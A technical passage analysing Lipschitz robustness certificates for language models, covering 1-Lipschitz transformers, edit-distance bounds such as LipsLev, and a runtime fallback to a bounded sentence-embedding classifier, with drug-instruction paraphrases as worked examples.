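The model that matched the standard transformer needed four times as much training text, and its bound of 10²⁶⁴ has no practical meaning. The true constant may be much smaller, because the model seems to operate far from the worst case that the bound assumes. Its largest internal value on one large batch of text was 160, compared with 148,480 for the standard transformer. Newhouse and colleagues left methods for tighter bounds to future work. On the much easier task of modelling Shakespeare's text, a model with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 had a lower loss than a larger published model, though they caution that the larger model may not have been tuned carefully.

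Accuracy alone is a misleading measure of this tradeoff. Dividing all the word scores of the last model by 10²⁶³ would reduce its bound to 10 without changing which word has the top score, so its accuracy would stay at 39.5%. But the model would then give every word almost the same probability, and its perplexity would rise to about 50,000. Mixing in fixed refusals lowers the bound in the same way. The perplexity of 156 is therefore the better measure of how much performance the model loses with a bound of 10.

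Even the bound of 10 guarantees very little about behaviour. It limits the root-mean-square change of the word scores, and with about 50,000 scores, a single one can change by up to 224 times that amount. If one word vector has a root-mean-square change of r, a single score may therefore change by up to 2,240r. The softmax result from the theory section then bounds total variation by 1,120r, which is vacuous once r exceeds 0.0009. Two unrelated word vectors of standard length are about 1.4 apart by the same measure.

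The distance in this bound also compares texts position by position and takes the largest difference. Replacing "withhold" with "administer" reverses the meaning but changes only one position. Rephrasing "Can I take ibuprofen" as "Is it OK to take ibuprofen" shifts every later word by two places, so nearly all positions change. Since only the largest difference counts, both edits can produce a text about 1.4 away from its original.

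### Transformers that are 1-Lipschitz by design

In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) construct a transformer with a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to its query, the vector being processed. If the context (the set of vectors the query attends to) is held fixed, moving the query by some distance moves the output by no more than that distance.

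Their attention layer subtracts a multiple η of the usual weighted average from the query. When the query and values are single numbers, the output changes with the query at the rate 1 − η · Var, where Var is the variance of the attended values under the attention weights. The same variance has no limit in the proof by Kim and colleagues, but this layer subtracts it, so it cannot raise the rate above 1. If the attended values lie between −R and R, the variance is at most R², so any η up to 2/R² keeps the rate between −1 and 1.

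The drawback is that each layer can take only a small step when the range is wide. The weighted average is at most R, so one layer can move the query by at most 2/R. At R = 100, that is 0.02, so a model would need many layers to do anything substantial.

The main theorem of Furuya and colleagues shows that such transformers can approximate, as closely as we like, any function with Lipschitz constant 1 in the query and a finite constant C in the context, provided the inputs stay within a limited range. The constraint therefore rules out only functions that violate it. The theorem doesn't show that training would find a good language model among the remaining functions.

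For a reworded question, the context constant C matters more than the query constant, because the wording is in the context. Furuya and colleagues prove that C is finite but give no value for it. They measure the distance between contexts with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the word vectors of one text must move to match those of the other. Replacing one word in a 12-word text with a word whose vector is 1.4 away gives a distance of at most 0.12. If this reverses the right answer, C must be at least 8.6 for the model to answer both versions correctly. In a 1,000-word prompt, the same replacement gives a distance of at most 0.0014, so C must be at least about 700. The required constant grows with the length of the text, as it does for older text vectorizers.

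### Certificates in edit distance

Some researchers count edits instead of comparing word vectors. This measure, the Levenshtein distance, doesn't require continuous inputs, so it fits text better than the distances above. LipsLev, a method from 2025, computes a Lipschitz constant in this distance for convolutional text classifiers, which slide small filters along the text. The constant, K, is the most that the output can change per edit. By the margin rule from the theory section, a classifier with K = 0.1 and a margin of 0.9 keeps its top label under any four edits.

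This guarantee makes sense for a task such as sorting news articles by topic, where a few edits rarely change the right answer, but not for a chatbot that answers questions. Any two different texts are at least one edit apart and total variation is at most 1, so every model satisfies the bound with K = 1, and only a smaller K is informative. The paracetamol and warfarin questions are one word apart and have opposite answers, so a model that answers both correctly needs K = 1 when we count edits in words. Counting in characters has the same result, since one insertion turns "5 mg" into "50 mg".

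A bound in edit distance can also allow the output to change more between paraphrases, where it should stay similar, than between instructions with different meanings. The instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" is 15 characters longer than its paraphrase "Do not give trial medication to people with a tight chest", so the two are at least 15 edits apart. The bound therefore permits an output change at least 15 times as large for this paraphrase as for one changed digit in a dose.

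### The missing lower limit on the encoder

All the constants in this section compare output changes with changes in word vectors or edits. The Lipschitz bound compares output changes with changes in the sentence embedding. Let t(x, x') stand for any of the other distances, and d(x, x') for the embedding distance. Passing from one to the other takes three lines:

1. A constant for the model gives D(f(x), f(x')) ≤ K · t(x, x').
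2. Suppose the encoder also satisfies t(x, x') ≤ M · d(x, x') for some constant M.
3. Then D(f(x), f(x')) ≤ K · M · d(x, x'), which is the Lipschitz bound with L = K · M.

Nobody seems to have proved line 2 for a sentence encoder with a useful M. Line 2 requires the embedding to move by at least t/M whenever the text changes by t, which is the reverse of the usual Lipschitz condition. Ordinary verification techniques give an upper bound on how far an encoder's output can move, but line 2 needs a lower bound.

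A good encoder violates line 2 by design, since it places paraphrases close together however different their words are. "Can I take ibuprofen if I have high blood pressure?" and "Is it OK to take ibuprofen when you have high blood pressure?" are six word edits apart, and their embedding distance in the earlier illustration is 0.32, so M must be at least 19. Since a useful model needs K = 1 in word edits, L is also at least 19, and the bound restricts only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.998. An ideal encoder would give exact paraphrases the same embedding, so no M would be large enough.

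Going through embedding distance also can't give a stricter limit than the one we already had in edits or word vectors. Line 2 makes M · d at least as large as t for every pair of texts, so K · M · d is at least as large as K · t. If the original limit is vacuous for a paraphrase, the derived one is vacuous too.

A useful proof would therefore have to address the joint problem by showing that the model ignores the same differences in wording that the encoder ignores. Relational verifiers would have trouble with this even on small networks. They compute a range for the difference between two copies of each unit, and if the two texts may be nearly the same, the range for every coordinate of the embedding contains 0. The only safe lower limit on the embedding distance is then 0, so the verifier can prove the Lipschitz bound only if it can show that the model's output doesn't change at all.

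### Comparing the model with a classifier that satisfies the bound

A developer could avoid this problem by comparing the language model with a small classifier g that reads only the sentence embedding. Suppose g satisfies the Lipschitz bound, which is easy to prove for a logistic classifier, and that the model's output is always within ε/2 of the classifier's. By the triangle inequality for total variation,

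D(f(x), f(x')) ≤ ε/2 + L · d(x, x') + ε/2.

If g satisfies the Lipschitz bound and f(x) is within ε/2 of g(e(x)) for every text x, the model satisfies the bound with slack ε. The second condition concerns one text at a time, so a single run of the model can refute it.

The developer doesn't have to prove that condition, because a program can enforce it. For each question, the program computes the outputs of both the language model and the classifier. It uses the language model's output if the two are within ε/2 of each other, and the classifier's otherwise. The combined system satisfies the bound with slack for every possible text, however large the language model is. The program needs the exact probabilities of a few possible answers, such as "yes", "no" and "ask a doctor", so this doesn't work for free text.

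The guarantee limits accuracy, since the system's output can never move far from that of a classifier that sees only the embedding. With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the outputs for the drug instruction and its reversal, whose embeddings are 0.28 apart, may differ by up to 0.58. This limits the system's average accuracy on the two to 79%, compared with 64% without slack. For a faithful rewrite whose embedding is 0.51 away, the output may change by up to 0.81.
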